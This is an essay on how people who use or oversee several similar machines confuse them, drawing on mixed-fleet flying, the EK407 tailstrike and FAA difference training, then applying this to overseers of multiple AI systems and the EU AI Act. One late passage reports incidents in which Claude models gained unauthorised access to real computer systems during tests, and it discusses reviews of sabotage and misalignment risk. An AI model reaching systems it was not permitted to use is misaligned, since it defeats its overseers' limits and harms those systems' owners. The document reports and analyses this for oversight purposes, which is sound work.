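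A user who suspects a change will learn more by repeating questions whose answers she has already checked. If a new version gets one in ten of her old questions wrong, she has a 35% chance of seeing no errors after repeating ten of them and a 4% chance after repeating 30. She should choose questions from several kinds of task, because Solomon and colleagues' participants often missed the damage on the familiar board. One wrong answer may be chance, but several are a good reason to relearn where the system fails, even if its name is the same.

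## What happened when pilots and drivers used several similar machines?

Trained pilots make few mistakes when they switch between aircraft that have a lot in common, but flying several types can make it harder for them to notice when something is wrong. Airlines call it mixed-fleet flying when the same pilots fly two or more types or variants of aircraft. Since 1996, for example, some airlines have had pilots fly both the Airbus A330 and the A340. These pilots get far more training than anyone who uses several chatbots, while drivers who switch cars usually get none.

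### When an old habit fits the wrong machine

Negative transfer is most likely when two machines look alike but need different actions. Lyall and Wickens, in *Mixed Fleet Flying Between Two Commercial Aircraft Types*, warn about similar displays and circumstances that call for similar but not identical actions, where the old action has a very different effect on the new machine. Their everyday example is switching between keyboards that have important function keys in different places. Someone who moves from a keyboard to a piano doesn't have this problem, because the piano doesn't prompt the old habit.

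Even aircraft of the same model can have different instrument layouts. Aviation Week's *The Challenges Of Staying Qualified In Two Aircraft* describes a group of pilots who routinely flew six planes. In five of them, the glideslope indicator, which shows whether the plane is above or below its proper path to the runway, was on the left instead of in the standard position. Four of those five had an indicator on the right that showed whether the plane was flying too fast or too slowly. A pilot who looked in the usual place for the glideslope indicator could therefore find the speed indicator instead.

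Lyall and Wickens tested how often negative transfer happens in practice. Airlines with approved mixed fleets typically let pilots go up to three months without flying one of the types, so in the worst case a pilot flies only one type for almost three months and has to fly the other the next day. Lyall and Wickens used a harder test, in which pilots flew only one type for six months, had no refresher training on the other, and then had to fly it.

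The researchers also analysed the differences between the two aircraft and concentrated on procedures where they expected negative transfer, meaning that experience with the first aircraft would worsen performance on the second. These procedures included engine failures and missed approaches, in which the pilot abandons a landing and climbs away. Even so, negative transfer occurred in only a small proportion of cases, though there were more after a longer delay.

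They counted cases leniently, including many differences that would not have met the usual statistical standards. Some of these differences may have been due to chance, but the low total is not the result of a strict test.

Much of the trouble seems to have come from the two aircraft having different procedures for an engine failure during takeoff, which led to different procedures for missed approaches as well. Lyall and Wickens expected most of the variability in the pilots' manoeuvres to disappear if the airline used the same procedures for both aircraft. They also advised using the same limits for both, such as the strongest permitted crosswind and the height for disengaging the autopilot, so that pilots wouldn't confuse one aircraft's limits with the other's.

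These results do not show that people can switch safely between any two machines, because the aircraft came from the same manufacturer and had many similarities in design and procedures. Specialists can also look for dangerous differences before pilots switch. Lyall and New (2005), in *Analysis Methods for Determining the Safety Consequences of Mixed-Fleet Flying*, did this for the Boeing 767-400 and 777. They separated differences that could have critical consequences, which needed testing, from minor ones that airlines could handle through procedures and training.

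### A takeoff at the wrong weight

On the night of 20 March 2009, Emirates flight EK407 tried to take off from Melbourne with 275 people on board and its speeds and engine thrust set for a plane 100 tonnes lighter. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's report, *Tailstrike and runway overrun* (2011), the error began when the first officer entered the plane's weight as 262.9 tonnes instead of 362.9 in the laptop he used to calculate the takeoff settings.

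The airline's procedures included five checks that should have caught the mistake. The captain was distracted while checking the laptop, and the two pilots skipped a spoken comparison of the weights. Later, the first officer saw the wrong figure on the flight plan, assumed he had miscopied it, and changed the 2 to a 3. In the last check, the captain compared two calculations of a reference speed that depends on weight. They should have been within 2 knots of each other, but one was 265 and the other 225. He accepted them, possibly because both began with 2 and ended with 5.

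The plane accelerated too slowly, and when the first officer raised its nose, the tail hit the runway. The captain applied full thrust. The plane left the ground beyond the end of the runway, struck a light and several antennae, and later landed safely.

All four pilots in the cockpit, including the relief crew, were qualified on three Airbus variants. In the previous two months, their takeoff weights had ranged from about 150 to 370 tonnes. They told investigators that the takeoff figures had become "just numbers". The ATSB concluded that mixed-fleet flying had made it harder for them to judge whether the figures were reasonable, and listed this among 12 factors that contributed to the accident.

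The EK407 pilots had seen so many different figures that a wrong one didn't stand out. Lyall and Wickens studied a different problem, in which pilots use a procedure that belongs to another aircraft.

Suppose a pilot makes half her takeoffs in a large variant that averages 340 tonnes and half in a smaller one that averages 220, each with a standard deviation of 15 tonnes. If she knows the large variant's usual range, a figure of 263 tonnes for that variant should alarm her, because it is about five standard deviations too low. If she has only a general sense of takeoff weights across both variants, the average is 280 tonnes and the standard deviation is √(15² + 60²), or about 62, so the same figure is only 0.3 standard deviations below average and looks normal.

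The EK407 pilots faced a harder problem than this. Both had flown the same variant, the A340-541, at weights between 200 and 300 tonnes, so 262.9 tonnes would not have looked impossible even if they had remembered that variant's usual weights perfectly. They needed to know what was reasonable for that flight. The plane weighed 226.6 tonnes without fuel, so a takeoff weight of 262.9 tonnes would have left only about 36 tonnes for fuel on a 14-hour flight. It actually carried about 135 tonnes of fuel.

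The pilots also did not notice from the acceleration that anything was wrong. All four said the takeoff felt like one in a heavy A340, specifically the A340-313K, another variant they were qualified to fly. Their experience with that variant may therefore have made a dangerous takeoff in a different one feel normal. But people judge acceleration poorly, especially in the dark, and it varies a lot between normal takeoffs because pilots often use reduced thrust.

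One accident can't show how much mixed-fleet flying increases the risk. Earlier research had found that serious errors of this kind occurred at least once a year over two decades, across many airlines and aircraft types. A French study also found that pilots in general struggled to tell whether takeoff figures were reasonable. The ATSB wrote that mixed-fleet flying "appears" to make this harder.

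In the previous 30 days, the captain had flown the A340-541 for 69 hours and the first officer for 83, so lack of recent practice doesn't explain the accident. Frequent practice can keep a procedure fresh without teaching people to recognise an unreasonable figure, especially when the normal range is wide.

Several changes after the accident made the airline rely less on pilots' sense of what was normal. Emirates required the two pilots to calculate the takeoff settings independently on separate laptops. Airbus was developing software to warn pilots if the speeds they entered did not fit the aircraft's weight. The ATSB also asked two industry organisations for guidance to help pilots form appropriate mental models of takeoff weights and settings, because what is reasonable for one variant may not be for another.

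### How regulators grade the differences

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) compares a new aircraft with one that pilots already fly and decides how much extra training they need. The FAA's *Flight Standardization Board Evaluations* (2025) sets out five levels of training.

| Level | Minimum training | Typical difference |
|---|---|---|
| A | Reading, such as a bulletin or a revised manual page | A radio panel in a different place |
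| B | A lecture or computer course | A system or procedure that needs explanation |
| C | Practice on a device that reproduces particular systems | A different flight management computer |
| D | Practice on a device that simulates flight in real time | Tasks that combine several skills |
| E | A full flight simulator, or sometimes the aircraft itself | Differences large enough that pilots may need a separate qualification |

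The level depends on how a difference affects the pilot. A radio panel in a new place is easy to see and get used to, so pilots only need to read about it. If a difference doesn't affect safety or what pilots need to know and do, the FAA gives it no level.

The FAA grades checking separately from training. At level A, pilots don't need a check straight after training. At level B, an examiner tests them on a particular task or system. An entry of C/B in the FAA's table means level C training and level B checking. The requirements can depend on which aircraft the pilot learned first. In the FAA's sample table, moving from one aircraft to another requires A/B, while moving in the opposite direction requires B/A.

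One of the FAA's tests measures transfer directly. Pilots fly a set of manoeuvres in a familiar aircraft and then repeat them in a new one they haven't trained on. If they perform well enough, the two aircraft are similar enough in handling to avoid level E. Otherwise, the FAA assigns level E, which requires a separate qualification.

Another test shows whether the proposed training works. After the training, pilots take a flight check and then fly under realistic conditions, with typical weather, routes and air traffic control. The FAA uses these flights partly to see what happens when pilots make mistakes related to the differences between the aircraft. A short check might miss such problems because it samples only a few skills in a highly structured setting.

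The FAA can also decide whether practice in one aircraft counts towards staying qualified in another. An earlier version of this guidance, *Guidance for Conducting and Use of Flight Standardization Board Evaluations* (2008), defines recent experience as a required number of takeoffs and landings within the previous 90 days. To show that two aircraft can share this credit, the manufacturer can have pilots refresh their skills in one and then make at least three takeoffs and landings in the other, without training on it or using the autopilot. If they fly safely enough, takeoffs and landings in one aircraft can count fully or partly for the other.

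The levels can rest on small tests and personal judgement. Cardosi, Yahoodik and Lennertz (2024), in *Human Factors Information and Processes*, reviewed the process as it stood before the latest revision and interviewed ten FAA staff. They found that a test usually involved only two or three crews in addition to the FAA's own pilots. If a difference would cause problems for one crew in five, there is a 51% chance that three crews would all cope with it (0.8³).

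Some of the criteria were also vague. Examiners had to judge how difficult pilots found the new aircraft compared with the old one, but the guidance gave no definition of difficulty or method for measuring it. When a crew failed, examiners had to decide whether the cause was the aircraft, the training or one unusual pilot. They had made such decisions by expert judgement, without recording how they reached them. Cardosi and colleagues recommended more standard criteria and a record of past decisions, but they saw value in letting the FAA fit each test to the aircraft.

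### The pilots' objections

The International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations (IFALPA) opposes mixed-fleet flying. IFALPA's *Mixed Fleet Flying* (2015) argues that differences in handling, cockpit layout, technology and procedures make it hard for pilots to stay highly competent and can reduce the margin of safety. It says airlines want mixed fleets because of cost and logistics.

IFALPA wants stricter rules for airlines that use mixed fleets anyway. It says pilots should have at least 12 months and 500 hours of experience on one type before they fly more than one. After they qualify on a new type, they should fly only that type for 50 hours or 20 flights to consolidate what they have learned. They should not fly two types in the same working period, and airlines should not pair two pilots who have little experience on the aircraft.

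IFALPA also considers the legal minimum of three takeoffs and landings every 90 days too low for mixed fleets. It wants pilots to divide their flying proportionately between the types, with at least one takeoff and landing on each in that period. It also recommends that airlines make manuals and procedures as alike as possible but keep training and checks for each type completely separate. This combination is sensible because similar procedures leave pilots with fewer differences to remember, and separate training makes them less likely to mix up those that remain.

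IFALPA represents pilots, who also have an interest in how airlines schedule them, and its position paper gives no accident rates for mixed and single-type fleets. The experience and recent practice that IFALPA demands would help with the forgetting that Lyall and Wickens tested. These requirements might not have prevented the EK407 accident, because Emirates already required 500 hours in the relevant role before mixed-fleet flying and at least one flight on each type every 90 days.

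### Drivers without difference training

An ordinary driving licence covers most cars, whatever their maker or equipment. Someone who has learned to use the driver assistance in her own car can collect a rental car at an airport and be on a motorway ten minutes later. Nobody has to tell her how the two cars differ, and she may not know which features the rental car has.

Some differences between cars are like the FAA's level A. If the indicator and wiper controls are the opposite way round from what a driver expects, she may turn on the wipers at the first junction. The mistake is obvious and usually harmless, and she can correct it immediately.

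Adaptive cruise control is more likely to cause serious negative transfer. It holds a chosen speed and slows down to keep its distance from the car ahead. Some versions can bring the car to a complete stop, while others hand control back to the driver at low speed. Many may also fail to respond to a vehicle that is already stationary. Drivers can't see these differences on a clear road, and may discover one only when they come up behind stopped traffic and the car doesn't slow down as expected.

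A simulator experiment could measure this risk. Some participants would first practise with a system that stops for stationary traffic, and others without any driver assistance. Both groups would then drive a car whose system does not stop for stationary traffic. If the first group braked later, that would be negative transfer. If both groups braked equally late, the cause would be that people expect too much of cruise control in general. Warning participants about the difference just before the drive would show how much a little training helps.

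### How far the comparison applies to AI

Chatbots meet the main condition for negative transfer, because they look alike but can need different treatment. For example, someone used to a system that declines questions it can't answer reliably may be too quick to accept another system's guesses.

The reassuring results from aviation are harder to apply to chatbots, because Lyall and Wickens studied trained professionals who flew two aircraft with much in common. Airlines can plan a fleet around such similarities, and regulators can refuse to let pilots count training or practice on one aircraft toward another that differs too much. People often choose a second chatbot because it does something the first one doesn't, and nobody checks whether they confuse the two.

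Regulators can also list the differences between aircraft because there are few types, each goes through certification, and their designs are fairly stable. When a manufacturer changes an aircraft, the FAA can evaluate it again and revise the training. A similar table for chatbots could cover visible features such as web search, but not every kind of question that each chatbot gets wrong, which even its developer may not know. An update could also make part of the table out of date. A company that uses a few AI systems for a few fixed tasks could probably make a useful table for training the people who oversee them.

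Aircraft controls respond more predictably than chatbots do, so a pilot can learn a lot about how an aircraft handles from a few practice flights, while users need more examples to learn how a chatbot behaves.

The loss of a clear sense of what is normal may carry over to AI more easily than the pilots' skill at switching. Suppose one chatbot gives page numbers whenever it has read a document, and another never gives them. Someone who uses only the first would probably notice if the page numbers were missing, and might ask whether it had opened the file. Someone who also uses the second is used to answers without page numbers and could easily overlook their absence.

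## What should people who oversee several AI systems know about each?

An overseer needs to know the few things about each system that should change what she checks. These are usually whether the system declines or guesses when it lacks an answer, which kinds of questions it gets wrong, and whether it has changed since she last tested it.

An overseer's mental model matters more than an ordinary user's because other people depend on it. A user who trusts the wrong chatbot to plan her holiday mostly harms herself, but an error that an overseer misses reaches people who may not know an AI system was involved.

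### A reviewer who changes systems

Suppose a reviewer at an insurance company handles customers' questions with the help of System A, a cautious AI system. Out of 100 questions a day, it declines 40 and answers 60, three of them wrongly. The reviewer answers the 40 herself and checks one in ten of the system's answers before they go out. She deals with 46 items a day, and an average of 2.7 wrong answers reach customers.

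The company then replaces A with System B, which answers all 100 questions and gets 15 wrong, with the wrong answers written as confidently as the right ones. If the reviewer keeps her old habits, she checks ten answers and has no refusals to deal with. On average, she catches 1.5 errors a day and misses 13.5, five times as many as before. Her work is also much easier, so she may well think B is the better system. In one sense it is, since it gets 85 questions right and A got 57.

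Her old habits worked because A's refusals alerted her to many of the doubtful questions, and B gives her no such signal. The example exaggerates a real difference. In the 2025 joint tests, Claude models declined to answer many questions on which OpenAI's o3 guessed.

Checking more of B's answers at random helps less than she might hope. If she checks 46, as many items as she handled with A, 8.1 errors a day still get through. But suppose 12 of B's 15 errors are among the 30 questions about claim deadlines. If she checks all 30 of those answers and 16 of the other 70, about 2.3 errors get through, slightly fewer than with A. These figures assume that she recognises every error she checks, which is optimistic.

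Switching from B to A would cause a different problem. Her routine would be to check answers about deadlines, with no time set aside for refusals. Forty customers a day would get no answer, and a manager who counted only wrong answers would think things had improved.

A simple rule shows which differences are worth learning. If checking an answer costs c, and letting a wrong one through costs L, she should check when the chance q that the answer is wrong satisfies

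q × L > c, or q > c/L.

Suppose someone oversees two AI systems, A and B. Checking an answer takes $4 of her time, and a wrong answer costs the company $50, so she should check any answer that is more than 8% likely to be wrong. A's answers are wrong 5% of the time, B's answers about deadlines 40%, and B's other answers about 4%. She needs to know that B is often wrong about deadlines so that she can check those answers. The difference between 5% and 4% doesn't affect which answers she should check, although she should still sample the others occasionally in case the error rate rises. If a wrong answer cost $200, the threshold would be 2%, and she should check every answer from both systems.

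### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act contains a general duty to teach staff about AI and, for "high-risk" systems, duties that apply to each system separately. High-risk systems include many used in recruitment, credit and policing, and AI in products such as medical devices. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the general duty and postponed those for high-risk systems.

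Article 4, on AI literacy, sets the general duty. It used to require companies to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. Since 27 July 2026 it has required them only to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", and it explicitly does not require them to guarantee any individual's level. Lawmakers said they relaxed the duty because the stricter version did not suit every organisation and burdened small ones.

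| Article | Who must act | Main requirement | Systems covered | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Providers and deployers | Support staff's AI literacy | All AI systems | 2 February 2025; new wording since 27 July 2026 |
| 13 | Providers | Supply instructions that describe the system's accuracy and limitations | High-risk | 2 December 2027 for listed uses; 2 August 2028 for products |
| 14 | Providers | Make it possible for people to understand, override and stop the system | High-risk | Same dates |
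| 26 | Deployers | Follow the instructions, monitor the system and assign competent overseers | High-risk | Same dates |

A provider develops a system or sells it under its own name, and a deployer uses it at work, as the insurance company does. If the company's system only answers customers' questions, it is probably not high-risk, so Article 4 is the only one of these four articles that would apply.

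Under Article 13 of the EU AI Act, a system's instructions must state the accuracy that deployers can expect and any known circumstances that could affect it. Where appropriate, they must also describe performance for particular groups of people. Under Article 14, overseers must be able to "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" of the system and stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically. Article 26 requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

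These three articles describe the system-specific knowledge that the reviewer lacked, but they treat each system on its own. A hospital could give a radiologist excellent instructions for each of five tools without telling her that one tends to raise false alarms where another misses disease. None of the articles limits how many systems one person may oversee.

Some overseers will also have proper instructions for one system and none for another. High-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but public authorities and their suppliers must comply by August 2030. For products already covered by equivalent safety law, the Commission may limit several of the Act's requirements, including Articles 13 and 14. It cannot use this power to limit Article 26, so deployers will still have to assign competent people to oversee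 these systems.

If a company turns another firm's AI system into a high-risk one, the amendment requires the original provider to tell that company about "known limitations and failure modes", unless the original provider clearly ruled out such a use in advance. The company, as the new provider, must then pass on what matters to the people who oversee the system.

Regulators' advice on Article 4 is more specific than the article itself. *AI literacy*, guidance from Germany's Bundesnetzagentur, advises organisations to teach a general understanding of AI and consider the risks of the specific system in its context. It also recommends refresher training, partly because systems change. According to the National Law Review, before the amendment the Commission considered it generally not enough just to refer staff to a system's instructions. Article 4 no longer demands any particular level of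 literacy, but under a recital quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, people who oversee high-risk systems should have an "adequate" level.

### Several AI tools in one radiology department

The same radiologist may read scans with one company's tool for brain bleeds and another's for fractures. *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow*, a review from May 2026, reports that tools differ in their terminology, data formats and rules for ranking urgent cases, and warns that these differences may affect how people interpret the results. For example, one tool might rank a scan first because it almost certainly shows a small abnormality, and another because there is a slight chance it shows a fatal one. A radiologist who reads both rankings the same way will misjudge at least one.

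Hospitals mostly treat this as the department's problem. *From plug-and-play to institution-calibrated radiology AI* recommends that hospitals test each tool on their own patients before using it, adjust its threshold if necessary, and monitor it afterwards. The American College of Radiology runs a programme, Assess-AI, to support that monitoring.

Adjusting thresholds could also make it easier for one person to oversee several tools. A tool that detects fractures typically gives each scan a score and raises an alarm if the score is above a threshold. With a higher threshold, it raises fewer false alarms but misses more fractures. A department could set two fracture tools to have similar false alarm rates, so that an alarm from either would call for similar caution, though the tools might still miss different fractures.

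Monitoring seems to be less developed than the recommendations. *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* is based on interviews with 16 radiologists, few of whom worked in places with robust monitoring. Manual methods such as periodic reviews of past cases were popular. The radiologists also lacked resources and knowledge of the relevant guidelines. Sixteen interviews are too few to show how common these problems are.

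The Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, has more experience than most. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) reports that its team had released 17 algorithms into radiology practice since 2019 and had recently begun to monitor them more closely. All 17 come from one developer, which can give them similar instructions and warnings. A hospital that buys each tool from a different company can't easily make them consistent in this way.

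*Establishing a framework for development, prioritization, and assessment of artificial intelligence technology* describes a large British teaching hospital with an AI board that meets monthly to oversee the department's AI tools. The board includes radiologists, radiographers, scientists, IT staff and managers. It can keep track of far more differences between tools than one doctor can, but a radiologist reading a scan at night still needs to know which difference matters at that moment.

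How to prepare radiologists to oversee several AI systems is unsettled. *Radiology AI training and assessment* lists among its unanswered questions what training radiologists need to guard against automation bias, and even what "AI literacy" means for them.

These papers describe how hospitals organise oversight, but they don't test whether a radiologist can keep track of how several vendors' tools differ. An experiment could train radiologists on two tools, one prone to false alarms and the other to misses, and then plant each tool's typical errors in its results. If the radiologists caught the first tool's false alarms but overlooked the second's misses, researchers could see that the habit of checking for false alarms had carried over. A control group trained on only one tool would show whether using two had made the radiologists worse at catching errors.

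### Remedies and the evidence for them

A short list of differences is the remedy that takes the least effort. The insurance reviewer's list might include only that B guesses where A declined, and that she should check every answer about a deadline. The best evidence that so little text can help comes from Longoni and colleagues, whose participants expected fewer errors from a second algorithm after reading that such algorithms had little in common. But those participants were judging algorithms described in a story. In the gauge experiment by Geels and colleagues, people had information about the aids and still treated them much alike. The list should therefore give instructions such as "Check every deadline", which is harder to ignore than "B is less reliable on deadlines".

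Aviation regulators let pilots learn the simplest differences between aircraft by reading, but require instruction or practice for the rest. People who oversee several AI systems probably need instruction or practice too. Feedback is likely to be the useful part of that training. In the third experiment by Jones and colleagues, students who had learned the right answers were much less likely to follow an AI advisor that had always been wrong. The experiment involved one advisor at a time, so it supports training on each system but doesn't show that people can avoid confusing one system with another.

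Employers could test overseers by planting known errors among a system's real answers. Ten planted errors are enough for a rough test. Someone who catches 90% of errors has a 93% chance of finding at least eight of the ten, while someone who catches half has only a 5% chance. The employer would have to repeat the test for each system, because a reviewer who finds one system's errors may overlook another's. The planted errors must also resemble the ones the system really makes, or the test will measure the wrong skill.

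Evidence suggests that simply announcing an update may not be enough. In a study by Solomon and colleagues, many participants accepted a worse version of an agent even after watching it play beside the old one. They chose better when they saw a board where the two versions differed most. A good notice would therefore show the cases that have changed most, especially those the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. Article 13 requires a provider's instructions to cover maintenance, such as software updates, and changes the provider had planned when the system was first assessed, but not to list new errors.

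Overseers also need to see which system and version produced each answer so they can connect an error with the right record. But a visible identity does little by itself. In the smart-home experiment, giving each room its own voice did not significantly change how much students relied on the automation. In the German university survey, people believed their own university's chatbot made fewer mistakes, although tests gave no evidence that it did. A plain label with the version and the date of the last change would probably be more useful than a friendly name and a logo, though this is a guess.

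Common standards would reduce the number of differences that overseers have to learn. The idea comes mainly from aviation, where Lyall and Wickens advised airlines to use the same procedures and limits for both aircraft in a mixed fleet. AI developers could agree, for example, that a system must mark any factual claim it has not checked against a source. If two systems both did this reliably, an overseer could check their claims in the same way. A standard that covers only appearance would make matters worse. If a green tick means "the system found a source" in one product and "the system is confident" in another, an overseer who has learned to trust the first will trust the second without good reason.

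The most expensive remedy is to give each overseer fewer systems. Pilots' associations ask for something similar when they oppose mixed fleets. A reviewer who can thoroughly check 40 answers a week can check 20 from each of two systems but only five from each of eight. No number of systems is clearly too many, however. The fighter pilots in the drone simulator distinguished one faulty drone from three good ones, while people with only two gauges confused the reliable aid with the unreliable one. Specialisation also has a drawback. Someone who has overseen only System A may assume that every AI system declines when it is unsure, which would leave her badly prepared to cover for a colleague.

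Of these remedies, feedback and well-chosen update notices have the most direct support from experiments with AI, though most of those experiments tested one system at a time. The arguments for common standards and smaller workloads come largely from aviation. An employer with little money could still start with a list of differences between the systems and a few planted errors, since both are cheap and whether staff caught the errors would soon show if the list was working.

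### Can overseers compare systems from their developers' documents?

Developers publish a system card with an AI model to describe how they tested the model and what they found. These cards can contain warnings that overseers need. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. It attributes them partly to poor operational security and partly to two tendencies in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. Earlier system cards had described both tendencies, but making this information public did not prevent the incidents.

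Comparing cards from different developers is harder. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies don't make structured, standardised safety claims that outsiders could clearly verify or refute. She also points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. If two developers use different tests, the better score may reflect an easier test.

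Cotra is concerned with catastrophic risk, but everyday mistakes are easier to compare. An outside tester can put the same factual questions to every model, as Artificial Analysis does. But those results usually cover only the model, not the finished product with a company's instructions and documents. The insurance reviewer can't learn from any developer's card how often System B misstates her company's deadlines, so she needs a test that uses the company's own questions.

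A safety judgement about one developer's models can be even harder to apply elsewhere. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its models are unlikely to have severe hidden misalignment, meaning goals or tendencies that its developers did not intend and have not found. The argument rests partly on earlier Anthropic models, which did not appear to have it, and partly on Anthropic's experiments with deliberately bad training, its particular training processes and its own alignment tests. Someone overseeing a Google or OpenAI model can't rely on most of this evidence, because those companies train different models in their own ways.

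The evaluation organisation METR reviewed that argument in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

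The argument from limited capabilities is the part of the judgement that could most easily apply to another developer. If a rival's model were no more capable in the relevant ways, it too might be unable to cause a catastrophe, however its developer had trained it. The rival's safeguards would still need a separate assessment, and the argument stops working when the models improve.

METR's other reviews have similar limits. In February, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) based some of its confidence on the weeks that Claude Opus 4.6 had spent in public use without a major incident, which is little evidence about any other model. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of 15 July had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already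 crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated AI research. An overseer who read only "low risk" would not know which date the finding applied to or that the models might have crossed that threshold.

Developers could help by stating which other systems an assessment covers. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic argued that its assessment of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 also applied to future models within a specified scope. Aviation regulators similarly let recent flights in one aircraft count towards another, but they require the manufacturer to demonstrate the similarity in test flights.

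Outsiders often can't check the evidence behind such a claim. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR extensive access but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is a more promising model for comparison. This pilot exercise assessed the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over the same month.

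### Nobody can learn dozens of changing systems

The obvious objection is that no overseer has time for all this. In the earlier chatbot example, a system's own record deserved half the weight once it included 16 checked answers. Suppose a company uses 20 AI systems for six kinds of task, and an overseer wants 16 checked answers for each combination. She would need 1,920 checks, which would take 48 weeks at 40 a week, and many of the systems would have changed before she finished. If each changed four times a year, she would face about three updates every two weeks.

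The usual answer is that people who oversee several AI systems can apply the same general caution to all of them and remember only the few differences that affect their decisions. AI systems share enough mistakes for general caution to be useful. For example, everyone who oversees them can learn to check quotations and to treat agreement between two chatbots as weak evidence.

Grouping systems makes this easier still. If the important differences are whether a system searches the web and whether it declines to answer when unsure, the 20 systems fall into at most four groups. Gathering 16 answers for each group and task would take 384 checks, or just under ten weeks. One person could do this for all the company's overseers, much as the hospital's AI board does for its radiologists.

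The grouping works only if systems in the same group fail in similar ways, and the company can't know that without testing some of them separately. The list will also leave out any failure nobody has found yet. A short list may make such failures harder to notice, because an overseer who has checked every deadline can feel she has finished.

General caution is also less useful than it sounds. The reviewer who checked 46 of System B's answers at random was being cautious, but she still let through more than three times as many errors as the one who knew where to look. People have limited time for checking, and without good information about a system, they are likely to use that time looking for the failures of whichever system they know best.

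Updates are the most serious difficulty. A company can shorten what its overseers have to remember, but someone still has to retest the systems when they change, and with 20 systems that is a permanent job. In *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, published by the privacy association IAPP, Johannes Walter, a researcher at the ZEW economic institute, says that "too many people perceive human oversight as a panacea". If a company can't keep its list of differences up to date, adding an overseer will not make its 20 systems safe. It would do better to use fewer of them for work where mistakes do a lot of harm.
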